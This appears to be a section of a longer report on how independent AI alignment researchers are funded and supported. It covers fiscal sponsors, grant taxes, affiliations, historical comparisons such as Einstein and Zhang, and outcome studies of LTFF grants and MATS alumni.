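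A post at a university may also bring help from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), the charity that Möhn once hoped would hire him. In 2023 BERI offered university groups and individual academics free services that were difficult to get through their universities, such as buying software and hiring experts. A 2022 BERI survey is some of the only evidence that such help changes what researchers produce. Of the 58 collaborators surveyed, 28 replied. They reported that 35% of the projects BERI had helped would not have happened otherwise, and that another 54% would have happened more slowly or with more work. These results may be biased, because the respondents had received a free service and about half of those asked did not reply. Still, the respondents already had university support, so administration can evidently obstruct research even for people with an employer.

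### Sponsors open to AI safety researchers

*Founder Toolkit* (2026), a directory updated in March, lists six fiscal sponsors near the top. They include Rethink Priorities, BERI, the new sponsor Beacon, and the AI Alignment Foundation, which gives independent researchers both grants and sponsorship. Players Philanthropy Fund, also on the list, hosts more than 600 charitable projects of all kinds. Ashgro appears separately at the end with no explanation, so applicants may want to ask whether it is still taking projects. Convergence Analysis also offers sponsorship and gives applicants an answer within two weeks of an introductory call, according to its *Fiscal sponsorships for AI safety research*.

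| Provider | Fee | Who can apply |
|---|---|---|
| Ashgro | Typically 5–10% of the money received (2025 terms) | AI safety projects in most countries, including a single researcher with a grant |
| Convergence Analysis | About 7% of spending | AI safety and governance programmes that spend at least $100,000 a year |
| Rethink Priorities | Usually from 14% | New and growing projects that fit its mission |
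| BERI | Free to selected applicants in 2023 | University research groups and individual academics |

A person with an ordinary one-year grant has fewer choices than the table suggests. Convergence Analysis would turn away a $60,000 project. Raft Foundation would have done the same for at least part of this year, because from late January to the end of May it reviewed only new projects with annual budgets of $150,000 or more (*How we work*). Such minimums make sense for a sponsor, because a 7% fee on $60,000 is $4,200, and a small project needs its own contract, payroll and accounts as a large one does. Two grantees who already work together might meet Convergence's minimum by applying as one programme.

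Demand also exceeds supply at Rethink Priorities, the sponsor with the widest range of services. By the end of 2025, it had received 195 expressions of interest and supported 15 projects, though some of the 195 may have been unsuitable or found another host. Its team had obtained 32 British and American work visas, which a researcher on a direct grant would struggle to get alone. BERI is growing too. In April 2026, it reported more than 115 collaborations in 15 countries and was looking for a deputy director to do what would be five or six people's jobs at a larger organisation.

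A funder's rules can exclude an otherwise suitable sponsor. Foresight Institute capped overheads at 10% in the call that closed in October, according to Manifund. If Foresight counts a sponsor's fee as overhead, Rethink Priorities' usual rate is too high. Applicants should therefore choose a sponsor before they submit a budget, and include the sponsor's fee in it.

### What a $60,000 grant leaves

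Möhn set his budget at $5,000 a month, or $60,000 a year. He remarked that this sounds like a lot to a student but not to a software developer. The money also had to cover social insurance, time off to do his accounts, and savings for periods without a grant.

The illustration below applies the 2026 federal tax rules to a single person in Texas, which has no state income tax. It assumes the researcher has no other income and that health insurance and computing each cost $500 a month. In the first column, the grant counts as self-employment income. In the second, a sponsor charges 10%, employs the researcher and buys the same insurance at the same price.

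| | Direct grant | Employed by a sponsor |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Sponsor's fee | $0 | −$6,000 |
| Computing | −$6,000 | −$6,000 |
| Health insurance | −$6,000 | −$6,000 |
| Social Security and Medicare taxes | −$7,630 | −$5,970 |
| Federal income tax | −$3,120 | −$2,500 |
| Left to live on | $37,250 | $33,530 |

A self-employed person pays both the employer's and the employee's share of Social Security and Medicare, which together are 15.3% of 92.35% of profit. On a profit of $54,000, that is $7,630. The researcher can then deduct the insurance, the standard deduction of $16,100 and half of this tax, which leaves $28,085 of taxable income. The income tax rate is 10% on the first $12,400 and 12% on the rest. Some self-employed people can claim a further deduction, which would save this researcher about $670.

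In the second column, the sponsor has $42,000 left for the salary and the employer's share of payroll tax, so the salary is about $39,000. The $6,000 fee reduces the researcher's income by only $3,720, because a smaller salary means less tax. At Ashgro's lowest rate of 5%, the researcher would keep about $35,770, and at 14% about $31,740.

Without a sponsor, the researcher has about $3,100 a month to live on. Saving enough for three months without a grant, as Möhn had in mind, reduces that to about $2,480 a month over fifteen months. The computing budget of $6,000 for the year is less than half of what a technical fellow at MATS can spend in a month. An experiment that needs more would have to be paid for with living money or a second grant.

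Whether the fee is worth paying depends on how much research time it saves. On a one-year grant, a 10% fee costs about as much as five weeks of funding. Someone who spends a day a month on accounts and paperwork loses about two and a half working weeks a year, so even if the sponsor took over every task, a 5% fee would only roughly break even and a 10% fee would not. An accountant might be cheaper. But someone who needs a visa, or whose donor can't pay an individual, may not be able to get a grant without a sponsor.

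### An affiliation in name only

The Ronin Institute, a New Jersey charity founded in 2012, was for years the best-known affiliation for scholars without a university. It dissolved in September 2024. Former members have since set up a separate charity in California, the Ronin Institute for Independent Scholarship 2.0, and bought the old web address. Members of the old institute must apply again to join the new one, and may no longer list the old one as a current affiliation.

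Membership of RIIS 2.0 costs $100 a year. Applicants need the equivalent of at least one year of university study and must first attend an event. A decision takes about 60 days. Members get an email address, a directory entry, online events and an affiliation to list on their papers, but no library, ethics board or grant administration. The institute has no paid administrative staff, and it states that an affiliation does not mean it has supervised or reviewed the research.

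A similar body, the National Coalition of Independent Scholars, checks applicants' credentials. The coalition says in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that journals and conferences accept it as an affiliation, though it has an interest in saying so. Either membership provides an affiliation for a submission form at little cost, but neither gives a funder a reason to trust the work, and the researcher remains responsible for the money and any liability. For a paper in machine learning, where readers can inspect the code, $100 may be better spent on computing.

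### One founder doing three jobs

An independent researcher can also set up an organisation. The founder of Coordinal Research did this after taking part in MATS in 2024 and leaving a job as a machine learning engineer. Coordinal planned to build a platform for automated safety research. A user would describe an experiment, and the system would write the code, run it and return a report.

The founder and a partner spent much of early 2025 on grant applications, none of which succeeded. They then raised $125,000 from an investor and registered a company in Delaware. That partnership ended in October, and a second one ended the following January. Each split required legal and financial work, including agreements about who owned the code. The founder described building an organisation, doing research engineering and running cloud infrastructure as three separate jobs, often done alone while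 also raising money. Amazon had given the company free computing credits, but account limits prevented the founder from spending them on the main experiments, so the founder paid another supplier.

In a final push in early 2026, the system's average score on RE-Bench, which tests how well AI systems do machine learning research, rose from 0.547 to 1.624 in a month, by the founder's own measurements and with outliers removed. This took about $30,000 of computing. A friend who tried the app couldn't work out the interface. In April, Coefficient Giving declined to fund a $1 million budget, citing too little research experience. By then the founder had burned out and decided to stop.

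The founder later wondered whether independent funding and a "mild affiliation" would have been better than having an organisation at all. That would have avoided incorporation, payroll and probably dividing a company between partners. If the same sum had come as a grant, a sponsor charging 10% would have cost $12,500 and might have saved months.

But several of Coordinal's problems had nothing to do with its legal form. AI companies released tools that did much of what the founder had built. The founder showed the work to almost nobody, kept adding features, and later thought the benchmark results should have come six to ten months earlier. A payroll provider would not have noticed these problems, but an adviser who asked to see the app every month probably would have. The interface could then have had its first test, and failed it, in the summer of 2025. A sponsor's fee also reduces a grant,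 and the founder warns that a small grant can do harm by keeping someone going without paying for the work itself.

### An incubator for individuals

Catalyze, which the founder of Coordinal attended, originally planned an incubator that might have provided such an affiliation. The incubator would have hired funded independent researchers as "employees" (Catalyze's quotation marks), taken over their administration, given them an institution to name on a CV and connected them with one another. This peer network was central to the plan, so Catalyze would have combined two substitutes for a supervisor that researchers otherwise have to find separately.

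Catalyze was once meant to spare independent researchers administration, but it now incubates organisations. *Founder Toolkit* describes a programme of co-founder matching, mentorship and seed funding. The founder of Coordinal went through it, found a co-founder and split up with that person within months, then later had two other partnerships. Some people need an organisation because their project requires a team, but for others the programme is now preparation for doing more administration.

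The original idea of an incubator still seems good. If it hosted 20 people with annual grants of $60,000 and charged 10% of each grant, it would collect $120,000 a year, perhaps enough for one administrator and some legal and accounting costs. Little would be left for advisers, so a funder would have to pay for them separately. The incubator would also have to cover its costs in months when several grants ended at once.

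### Whether a sponsor limits research freedom

When Catalyze described its plan, an independent alignment researcher asked what obligations would come with being an "employee". The organiser replied that sponsorship should not constrain the research at all. This is probably right about the choice of topic, but a sponsor that is legally required to keep complete control over the money can refuse a purchase or, in the extreme case, stop paying for a project. Northeastern Law's *Nonprofit QA Resource Fiscal Sponsorships* (2025) notes that some sponsors keep significant oversight of a project's activities and restrict its spending, while others allow more autonomy.

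In practice, most of the limits concern procedure. In *Seeking New Impactful Projects To Support in 2025*, Rethink Priorities promises that founders keep their decision-making authority, but acknowledges that working within another organisation's policies reduces flexibility. As an American charity, Ashgro can't host election campaigns and can do only limited work to influence legislation. This matters to someone who wants to campaign for an AI safety bill but hardly affects someone studying classifiers. Ownership may matter more, because in many countries an employer owns what its employees produce at work unless the contract provides otherwise. A researcher should therefore get the rights to code and papers in writing before signing.

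Sponsors leave researchers free by staying out of their work, but this also means that nobody at the sponsor checks the research. Convergence Analysis handles grants, payroll, filings and bookkeeping, and leaves research, fundraising and recruitment to the project. Rethink Priorities can also help a project's managers with goal-setting and performance reviews, but this doesn't help a researcher who works alone and has no manager.

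A sponsor can also shut down. When Open Collective Foundation closed, an environmental group in Colorado could no longer accept donations or raise funds, as the group recalls in Boulder.Earth's *Please support our new Fiscal Sponsorship Program*. It then created its own sponsorship programme, which a lone researcher could hardly do. Legislation could also put fiscal sponsorship at risk. In February 2026 Senator Cruz introduced the SPONSOR Act, which would threaten the practice, according to *Senator Cruz’s proposed legislation threatens fiscal sponsorship of charitable activities*. Before signing, a grantee should ask how much notice the sponsor must give and whether unspent money can move to another charity, because a researcher whose salary, insurance and visa all depend on the sponsor could lose all three at once.

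## Unaffiliated research in other fields

One alignment researcher has argued that no other field lets junior people work without clear structures and supervision, so it is reasonable to be sceptical of the practice. A reader replied that Einstein had his miracle year under those conditions. Einstein had more support than this reply suggests, and one success would prove little even if he had worked without any.

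### What Einstein had in 1905

In 1905 Albert Einstein was 26 and worked full time at the Swiss patent office in Bern. Between March and September he sent the journal *Annalen der Physik* four papers that changed physics, including the one on special relativity. Martinez (2009), in *Discovery and Invention*, quotes the historian John Stachel, who says Einstein was largely self-taught and had never seen a theoretical physicist, "let alone worked with one".

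But by 1905 Einstein had a diploma from the Zürich Polytechnic, with an overall grade of 5 out of 6, and had published five papers in the *Annalen* between 1901 and 1904, according to *Albert Einstein*. Some of that early work repeated results that the American physicist Josiah Willard Gibbs had already published. A supervisor who knew the literature might have warned him. By then he was also earning extra money by writing short reports on other people's publications, according to the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science's *Einstein published 26 papers in 1905*, so he had a reason to keep reading.

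Einstein did have a supervisor, Alfred Kleiner of the University of Zürich, for his doctoral thesis, a separate piece of work on the size of molecules. Einstein recalled that Kleiner returned the 24-page thesis because it was too short, according to *Einstein's Patents and Inventions* (2017). Kleiner and the mathematician Heinrich Burkhardt later approved it. Both missed a mistake in a formula for how suspended particles thicken a liquid. The mistake came to light about five years later, when experiments in Paris disagreed with the formula.

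Einstein also had people to talk to. In 1902 he began meeting Maurice Solovine, a philosophy student who had answered his advertisement for private lessons, and Conrad Habicht, a mathematician. They called themselves the Olympia Academy and debated books on physics and philosophy. *The collaboration of Mileva Maric and Albert Einstein* (2015) credits the group with a significant role in his development. He could still write to members who moved away, and in 1905 he described his new papers in a letter to Habicht.

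Einstein's most important critic was Michele Besso, an engineer six years older who joined him at the patent office in 1904. Besso knew a lot of physics, mathematics and philosophy, according to *Albert Einstein at the Zürich Polytechnic* (2012), and colleagues at the office consulted him because he understood new cases quickly. According to the chronology in Martinez's *Publications in the History of Science and Math* (2011), Einstein tried to modify the existing theory of electrodynamics from mid-1904, then took a break in early 1905, stressed and frustrated. In May he discussed the problem thoroughly with Besso and had his breakthrough the same month. The *Annalen* received the manuscript on 30 June. *Einstein and Besso* (2014) recounts that Einstein thanked Besso in it.

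Outsiders may have found it easier to publish in Einstein's time than they would now. The *Annalen* required authors to name only the city they were writing from, according to *Albert Einstein's close friends and colleagues from the Patent Office* (2012), so Einstein did not need the kind of affiliation that the Ronin Institute later offered.

When Einstein wrote his four famous papers, nobody chose his problems or checked that he kept working on them, and he had no reference strong enough to get him a university post. He did have research training, a salary, friends who kept him company and a critic, Besso, who understood the work. Besso questioned Einstein without having any authority over him, as Pope did with Turner. An alignment researcher with five published papers, a secure job and a colleague like Besso would be unusually well supported.

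### The people nobody writes about

Famous unaffiliated researchers are a misleading sample because people who worked alone and failed seldom get biographies. Drawing conclusions only from those who succeeded is called survivorship bias.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 10,000 people work alone on hard problems and one in 1,000 makes a great discovery, while 500 people work under supervisors and one in 100 does. The supervised researchers are ten times as likely to succeed, but ten of the fifteen who become famous worked alone. Someone who reads all fifteen biographies might therefore conclude that working alone is better.

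The same bias affects advice about how to work. Suppose that 8,000 of the 10,000 loners ignored all criticism, and that this halved their chance of success. About seven of the ten famous loners would still have ignored criticism, because so many loners did. Those seven might then recommend the habit in their memoirs.

To correct for this, we would need to know how many patent clerks, teachers and engineers were also writing physics papers in 1905, and what became of their work. Einstein's case proves that a person in his position could do great research, but a funder can't use it to predict how the next hundred applicants will do.

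### A proof that strangers could check

The mathematician Yitang Zhang worked with much less company than Einstein. In 2013 he proved that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers differ by less than 70 million. Nobody had previously proved any such limit, though mathematicians suspect that infinitely many pairs differ by only 2. Zhang had a doctorate from Purdue University and had spent years in jobs outside mathematics, including keeping the books for a friend's sandwich shops. By 2013 he was a little-known lecturer at the University of New Hampshire, where nobody directed his research.

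The *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, accepted Zhang's paper about five weeks after he submitted it. The referees did not need to know or trust him, because a complete proof contains everything an expert needs to check it. Zhang had no supervisor to help him choose the problem or find mistakes along the way, but strangers could reliably judge the finished proof.

Other mathematicians then improved his result in public. Polymath, a series of online collaborations that Timothy Gowers started in 2009, took up the problem under Terence Tao. Within months the participants had reduced the bound from 70 million to 4,680, and with the help of a new method by James Maynard they later reached 246. Participants could improve one step of the argument without mastering the rest, and the others could see whether the bound fell. However, most of the main contributors were professional mathematicians,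 so Polymath is better evidence about open checking than about amateurs.

Amateurs play a larger part in the study of variable stars, whose brightness changes over time. Since 1911 the American Association of Variable Star Observers has collected brightness estimates from people with their own telescopes. An observer estimates a star's brightness by comparing it with neighbouring stars of known brightness. A badly wrong estimate will usually stand out from other people's estimates of the same star. Professional astronomers use these records because they can't watch thousands of stars for decades themselves.

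These observers do not need a supervisor or much of a reputation, because the association has already chosen the method and overlapping observations expose mistakes. But they give up most of the freedom that draws people to independent research.

### More freedom and more criticism

The best evidence on freedom in research comes from American biology. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) begins with the geneticist Mario Capecchi. In 1980 reviewers at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder, advised him to drop one of his three proposed projects. He put almost all his effort into that project and shared a Nobel Prize for the results in 2007. Capecchi has said that his funding would have ended abruptly if he had not had good data in time. Few people would then have heard the story, so the paper compares groups of scientists.

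A typical NIH grant pays for a particular project for three to five years, and failure makes renewal unlikely. Applicants receive critiques of varying quality and no meaningful feedback between reviews. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private foundation, instead appoints researchers, usually for five years, and lets them abandon whatever isn't working. Its first review is lenient, and researchers it does not renew get two more years of funding while they look for other support.

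The freer scientists also got better criticism. At renewal, Howard Hughes investigators defend their work in person before a panel of eminent scientists from outside the programme. They also attend annual meetings where other investigators criticise their work, suggest ideas and sometimes become collaborators. According to the economic theory behind the study, this feedback should help, because people who explore without it may waste more time on bad ideas.

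The study followed 73 investigators appointed between 1993 and 1995 and compared them with 393 biologists who had won prestigious early-career prizes and depended mainly on ordinary grants. At the start, the investigators had published an average of 8.5 papers that ranked in the top 1% by citations, versus 3.7 for the prize winners.

Azoulay and colleagues dealt with this by estimating each person's probability of appointment, *p*, from characteristics such as career age, gender, type of laboratory, previous funding and number of highly cited papers. They dropped four investigators whose records no prize winner could match, and 45 prize winners who had almost no chance of appointment. They weighted the remaining prize winners by *p*/(1 − *p*), so a winner with a 50% chance counted nine times as much as one with a 10% chance. They then compared how much each group's output changed after the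 appointments.

Appointment raised the number of papers by 39% and the number in the top 1% by 97%. The second figure is uncertain, since its standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from about 23% to 215%. Investigators also published 35% more papers that did worse than any of their earlier ones, changed topics more, and used newer keywords. This suggests that they took more risks, which would be harder to explain if the foundation had merely picked people who were about to succeed.

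The two groups published at similar rates for three years after appointment, and the investigators pulled ahead only after four or five years. A funder who compared them after a twelve-month grant would therefore have concluded that the freedom had no effect.

The study can't separate the effect of freedom from the effects of the other things investigators received, including generous budgets. Per dollar, investigators did not publish more than scientists funded by the NIH. The selection panel may also have recognised promise that was not recorded in the data. None of the investigators were independent researchers in the sense used here, because they stayed at their universities and typically led groups of 10 to 25. The results support giving proven researchers patient funding along with expert criticism, but not removing the criticism, because no group in the study had freedom without it.

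### Skipping the postdoctoral stage

The NIH has also funded some scientists to leave supervision early. New biologists usually spend years as postdoctoral researchers in someone else's laboratory before running their own. Since 2011 the Early Independence Award has let a few skip this stage. It provides about $250,000 a year in direct research costs for up to five years. The host institution is supposed to provide an advisory environment "as opposed to mentoring", which is close to the difference between an adviser and a supervisor.

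Tinkle, Han and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of the NIH Early Independence Award Initiative*, compared the first 39 recipients with 117 scientists who had won their first major NIH grant in the usual way. They matched the groups by the year, length and size of the award, and checked that the mix of research areas was similar.

| | Early independence | Usual route |
|---|---|---|
| Research experience after final degree or clinical training (survey respondents) | Under 2 years | 3–12 years |
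| Papers per award, within six years of its start | 15.7 | 13.0 |
| Citations per paper per year, where the recipient was first or last author | 9.3 | 6.2 |
| Won a further NIH research or career grant | 51% | 53% |
| Average time until that grant | 3.8 years | 3.7 years |

The early starters' papers received significantly more citations, and they were about as successful at winning later grants. They kept up with people who had several more years of experience, but this doesn't show that most new doctorates could, because universities choose whom to put forward and the NIH then looks for exceptional candidates. For a fairer comparison, Tinkle and colleagues looked for equally exceptional people and found 17 holders of similar private awards, but 14 of them had also won the NIH award.

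Among those who answered a survey, only 48% of recipients had felt prepared to manage technical staff when they applied, compared with 77% of the comparison scientists. One recipient wrote that mentorship was critical at every stage of an academic career and had taken several years to obtain. This person needed help with setting up a group, mentoring its members and balancing research with teaching, rather than with research questions. Another found that much of the original proposal was difficult, wrong or not worth doing, and valued the freedom to fail. Only 25 recipients and 39 comparison scientists completed the survey, so it could reliably detect only large differences.

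An alignment researcher who works alone has no staff to manage, so would avoid some of these problems. But the recipients had recently completed a doctorate or clinical training and had laboratories, colleagues and up to five years of funding. Someone who leaves a software job on a one-year grant lacks most of this. The NIH cancelled the 2026 round because of administrative delays but expects to offer the award again for 2027.

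### Programmers without teachers

The Recurse Center in New York serves people with more ordinary track records. It began in 2011 as Hacker School and runs retreats, typically six or twelve weeks long, where programmers work on whatever they choose. It has no teachers, grades or set curriculum, and it charges no tuition. The centre earns its money from companies that recruit its alumni.

Participants give each other much of the help a teacher otherwise would. They program in pairs, present what they have made and ask whoever is nearby for help. Under the centre's social rules, they shouldn't act surprised when someone doesn't know something, or interrupt with corrections that make no difference to the conversation. This makes it easier to admit ignorance. Applicants must pass interviews, including one in which they program with someone, so the group starts with people who can work together.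 The alumni's later success therefore partly reflects who was admitted.

The retreat format suits programming because people can usually tell when a program doesn't work. A participant can try an idea, see it fail and ask a neighbour about it within a few hours. A similar retreat would probably work well for someone learning the engineering behind alignment experiments. In original research, though, neighbours could help get the code running without noticing that the experiment addresses the wrong question.

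### What carries over to alignment

Training before independence is the condition that carries over most easily to alignment research. Einstein had a diploma and several published papers, Zhang had a doctorate, and the NIH chose people who had already proved themselves as researchers. Möhn, by contrast, attempted original work before he had studied machine learning properly. Funders can look for evidence of training in an application and, if it is missing, pay for upskilling first.

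An independent alignment researcher could also find a critic like Besso, since one well-informed friend with time to argue is enough. Patient funding is harder to get. The Howard Hughes investigators took four or five years to pull ahead, while many independent researchers must show results within one. A funder could copy the foundation's practice of paying for a further period after it decides not to renew. A part-time job can also support slow research, because the pay doesn't depend on the results. Einstein worked full time, but few people can do what he did in the hours left over.

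Only some alignment research can be checked as reliably as work in mathematics or physics. Zhang could convince strangers with a proof, and an experiment exposed the error in Einstein's thesis after two professors had missed it. In alignment, anyone with the data can check whether a classifier detects false statements on new subjects, and a mathematician can check a theorem about reward. It is much harder to check whether such a theorem applies to trained AI systems, the doubtful point in Turner's case, and the systems that matter most may not exist yet. An unknown researcher with a conceptual argument therefore depends much more on reputation than Zhang did, because readers have to decide whether the argument is worth their time before they can judge it.

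Independent researchers can still use the variable star observers' method for the parts of their work that are easy to compare. For the classifier project, five volunteers could each write eighty test sentences in an afternoon without knowing any machine learning. If the researcher reported the classifier's score on each person's set separately, a set in which the word "not" gave away the false sentences would probably produce an unusual score. The volunteers could not learn from comparing scores whether a detector of false statements would make future AI systems safer.

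## What outcome studies show about grantees and structured programmes

Hardly anyone has studied what became of independent alignment researchers and their projects. The closest attempt covers early LTFF grants of every kind. Several training programmes have also published figures about their alumni, but most don't compare them with similar people who received no support.

### Twenty-three early grants

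In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, Sempere (2021) judged grants from the LTFF's November 2018 and April 2019 rounds, so every grantee had had at least two years to produce something. He briefly searched Google, LessWrong and the EA Forum for each grantee, then sorted the grants by how well they had turned out. He left out five grants, worth $195,000, because of possible conflicts of interest.

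| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped for | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 |

Eleven of the 23 grants (48%) met or exceeded expectations. If all six unclear grants also did, the share would be 74%. These six were larger than the rest, at about $48,000 each compared with about $30,000 for the eleven successes. As a result, more than a third of the money went to projects that Sempere could not judge.

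After following up some of the grants, he found that a few had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find, though he had at first been inclined to treat a lack of search results as a sign of failure. An evaluator who counted papers would therefore have marked some working researchers as idle.

The study has no separate results for individual researchers. Sempere wrote up each grant privately and shared the document with some of the LTFF's managers. He published only two cases, partly because a mistaken or harsh public verdict could hurt someone who had taken a reasonable risk. One grant paid Robert Miles to make videos about alignment and the other supported a community centre in Moscow, so neither case involves research.

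Choosing an outcome measure is hard even when the output is public, as it was in the Miles case. His videos averaged about 20,000 views at the time of the grant, and the nine he made over the next two years averaged 107,000. Sempere rated the grant more successful than expected, but noted that its value probably depends on whether the videos lead people to become researchers or donors, which he could not measure.

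Grantees who had already done the kind of work they proposed seemed to do significantly better. Joseph Bloom's case fits this pattern, since his funders could look at six months of independent work before they paid for more. But the pattern came from one person's reading of 23 varied grants, and requiring such experience would exclude people who can't afford to work unpaid first.

### Progress reports that outsiders never see

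The LTFF had progress reports that it could have used for a better evaluation. Grantees submit them every six months, according to a representative of the fund in the comments on *Review of past grants*, which criticises a $100,000 grant for a video game about AI safety. Another commenter had looked for published assessments of past grants by EA Funds in 2022 and found none. One of the LTFF's managers was "quite sad" about this and would have prioritised public retrospectives with more time. The fund had also commissioned some evaluation work, but was unhappy with the results.

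The critic who brought up the video game also claimed to have found independent researchers whose proposals had not led to any published papers. The fund's representative asked for the list to check it against the internal reports. That check would have been useful because a missing paper can mean an abandoned project, a negative result or a forum post that the critic did not count.

Supporters of the fund argue that a low success rate is acceptable if a few grants do enormous good. That may be true, but a fund whose value comes from a few grants is hard to evaluate with a small sample. Suppose one grant in 20 produces nearly all the value. A random sample of 23 grants would have a 31% chance of containing none of the important ones (0.95²³), and an evaluator could easily conclude that an excellent fund had achieved nothing.

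EA Funds has promised that its new Transformative AI Fund will publish quarterly reports, including assessments of impact, with the first due before the end of 2026. The LTFF's last lead wrote in *Closing the LTFF* that its track record mostly reflects particular people's judgement, so even a thorough study of its grants might be little help in predicting which grants its successor will make.

### Surveys of MATS alumni

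MATS has published more about its alumni than any other programme considered here. In 2024 it surveyed people from its first four programmes, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023, and 72 (46%) replied. Of those who replied, 49% were working or interning on alignment or on methods for controlling AI systems, and another 29%, about 21 people, were doing alignment research independently. MATS combines the two groups to report that 78% were still in the field.

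The people who did not reply could change this figure a lot. A response rate of 46% implies about 157 alumni in total. If none of the non-respondents were still in the field, the true share would be 36%, and if all of them were, it would be 90%. Neither extreme is likely, but people who have left alignment have less reason to fill in a survey about it.

In the same survey, 68% of respondents had published alignment research during or since the programme, most commonly a LessWrong post, and 78% said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. The second figure is the closest the survey comes to comparing outcomes with and without MATS, but respondents had to imagine what they would have done otherwise. Someone who turned down a doctorate to join MATS may not know what they would have published as a doctoral student.

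MATS ran another alumni survey in the third quarter of 2025 and analysed 106 of the 123 replies. According to the analysis, participation was voluntary, and engaged and successful alumni were more likely to take part. About 64% of the 106 reported a publication after the programme. The employment figures are much harder to believe. When the cohorts are added up, about 95% of respondents are counted as being at an AI safety organisation and 81% at a frontier AI company, so at least three quarters would have to be in both categories. Either the categories overlap almost completely or the answers were coded incorrectly.

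In its advertisement for summer 2026, MATS reported that about 80% of its alumni worked directly in AI safety or security. Even if that is accurate, getting a job at a company doesn't show that the programme taught someone to do research without a supervisor. MATS could learn more about this by asking the 21 people who were working independently in 2024 what they had finished, who had criticised it and whether they wanted to continue.

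### The price of a new researcher

AI Safety Camp puts people into teams that work part time on a research project. Its organisers commissioned an assessment from the consultancy Arb Research. While appealing for money to keep the camp going, they quoted a preliminary result that the programme creates one new AI safety researcher for about every $12,000 to $30,000 of funding. The edition then under way had 130 participants in 26 projects.

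If half of the people counted would have become researchers anyway, the camp would be paying $24,000 to $60,000 for each additional researcher. That could still be a good price, since BlueDot's average career transition grant costs about $63,000 and not every grant produces a researcher.

The figure also doesn't measure the quality of the research. One sceptic compared a camp team's forum post with one the sceptic had written in nine person-weeks, thought the team's was slightly worse, and guessed that it had taken 24 person-weeks. A member of the team put it at 12 to 15 and said that the team were beginners who had spent much of that time learning the subject. The post may have been a modest piece of research and a good way to learn, but a count of new researchers doesn't separate the quality of the research from what the team learned.

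A donor who adds up the successes that programmes report can also count the same person twice. Career records for nine fellowships show nine people who went directly between AI Safety Camp and MATS, and each programme could reasonably list all nine as successes.

### Five people building their own agendas

Refine came closest to preparing people for independent research. Conjecture, an AI safety company, ran it in 2022 to produce researchers with radically different agendas of their own. Its organiser followed up on what each of the five participants did next. Two were pursuing their own research ideas, though these were not radically different from existing approaches. A third was still developing an agenda, a fourth had found a neglected way to help the field grow, and the fifth felt they needed more upskilling first. Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* (2022) scores this as 0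 out of 5 on the original target.

The participants were much happier with Refine than the score suggests. In the exit survey, all five said they would highly recommend it and that it had been more useful than what they would otherwise have done. They also published about 25 posts on the Alignment Forum. If Conjecture had reported only the survey, Refine would have looked like a complete success. The organiser deserves credit for stating the target and admitting that the programme missed it.

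Five people are too few to show that the approach can't work. If each participant had a 20% chance of developing a radically new agenda, there would still be a 33% chance that none of them did. Someone else who knew the programme thought that Refine was too short and that the target was too harsh, because even a good programme would rarely produce new directions.

The organiser mainly blamed selection and structure. Refine had advertised on websites and chat groups used by effective altruists and rationalists, so it attracted similar people and was unlikely to recruit a linguist or a sociologist. The organiser thought future researchers of this kind needed to tolerate the emotional and material difficulties of independence, generate ideas, learn from their mistakes and want to start conceptual work immediately. Most participants did well on these traits, but each needed to improve on at least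 one.

In hindsight, the organiser would have given participants a broad tour of existing research and had them look for holes in models of alignment much earlier. Participants mostly received feedback on their own ideas, which the mentor had to work to connect to the alignment problem. The proposed changes are plausible, and resemble Benson-Tilsen's advice to propose a complete solution and find out why it fails. But Refine did not run a second cohort, so nobody tested them.

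### How a useless programme can appear to double success

A programme that admits strong applicants will have successful alumni even if it does nothing for them. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 1,100 people apply for 100 places. Of these, 200 are strong applicants who have a 60% chance of becoming productive researchers, and the other 900 have a 20% chance. The programme has no effect on anyone, but its reviewers recognise talent well enough to fill 75 of the places with strong applicants.

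| | Strong applicants | Other applicants | Later successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admitted | 75 | 25 | 45 + 5 = 50 | 50% |
| Rejected | 125 | 875 | 75 + 175 = 250 | 25% |

Alumni succeed twice as often as rejected applicants. The whole difference comes from who got in, because in both rows strong applicants have a 60% chance of success and the others have a 20% chance.

An evaluator could try to correct for this by comparing people with similar records. Suppose 60% of the strong applicants and 8% of the others had published before they applied. Among applicants who had published, 58% of those admitted and 41% of those rejected would later succeed. The programme would still appear to help, because the reviewers had recognised strengths that the publication record only partly reflects.

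MATS is much more selective than this example. It had about 2,200 applicants for summer 2026 and made about 120 offers (MATS, 2026). There is also direct evidence that some of its alumni's later success was predictable. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* used information from applications, such as education and test scores, to predict which fellows would publish afterwards. Given one fellow who published and one who didn't, the predictions ranked them correctly about three quarters of the time, compared with half for guessing. The analysis tested its predictions on the same small groups used to make them, so they would probably be less accurate for new fellows.

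Reviewers can also select for things that turn out not to matter. In three MATS cohorts, a coding test predicted who was admitted but had almost no relation to mentors' later ratings of the admitted fellows. Information from applications explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in those ratings, depending on the cohort. These relationships may be weak partly because only admitted fellows were rated, and they were more alike than applicants in general. But if application forms contain so little of what matters, an evaluator who has only the forms can't fully correct for selection either.

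### Mentors, peers and longer funding

In the 2024 survey, 72% of MATS alumni rated mentorship as the most valuable part of the programme or a significant part of its value, and 82% said the same of their peers. The mentors who helped least generally had very little time for their fellows or less mentoring experience, which is another reason for funders to specify what an adviser will do. The ratings can't show whether alumni would have produced worse research without mentors or peers, because every respondent had both.

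Asked in the 2025 survey how MATS had helped, people chose better research or technical skills (32), a stronger CV (30), professional connections (24), a reference from their mentor (21) and individual support from staff (13). References and connections help people get jobs and grants without necessarily improving their research.

In one survey response, an alumnus who had been applying for safety jobs for years wrote that short-term grants were now too stressful. The publication records also allow a rough comparison between fellows who stayed on for an extension and those who didn't, because cohort numbers ending in .1 appear to mark those who stayed. The records assign each fellow to the last phase they attended.

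| MATS cohort | Published, main phase only | Published, with extension |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 14 of 26 (54%) | 19 of 25 (76%) |
| 6 | 26 of 42 (62%) | 31 of 33 (94%) |
| 7 | 19 of 27 (70%) | 37 of 46 (80%) |
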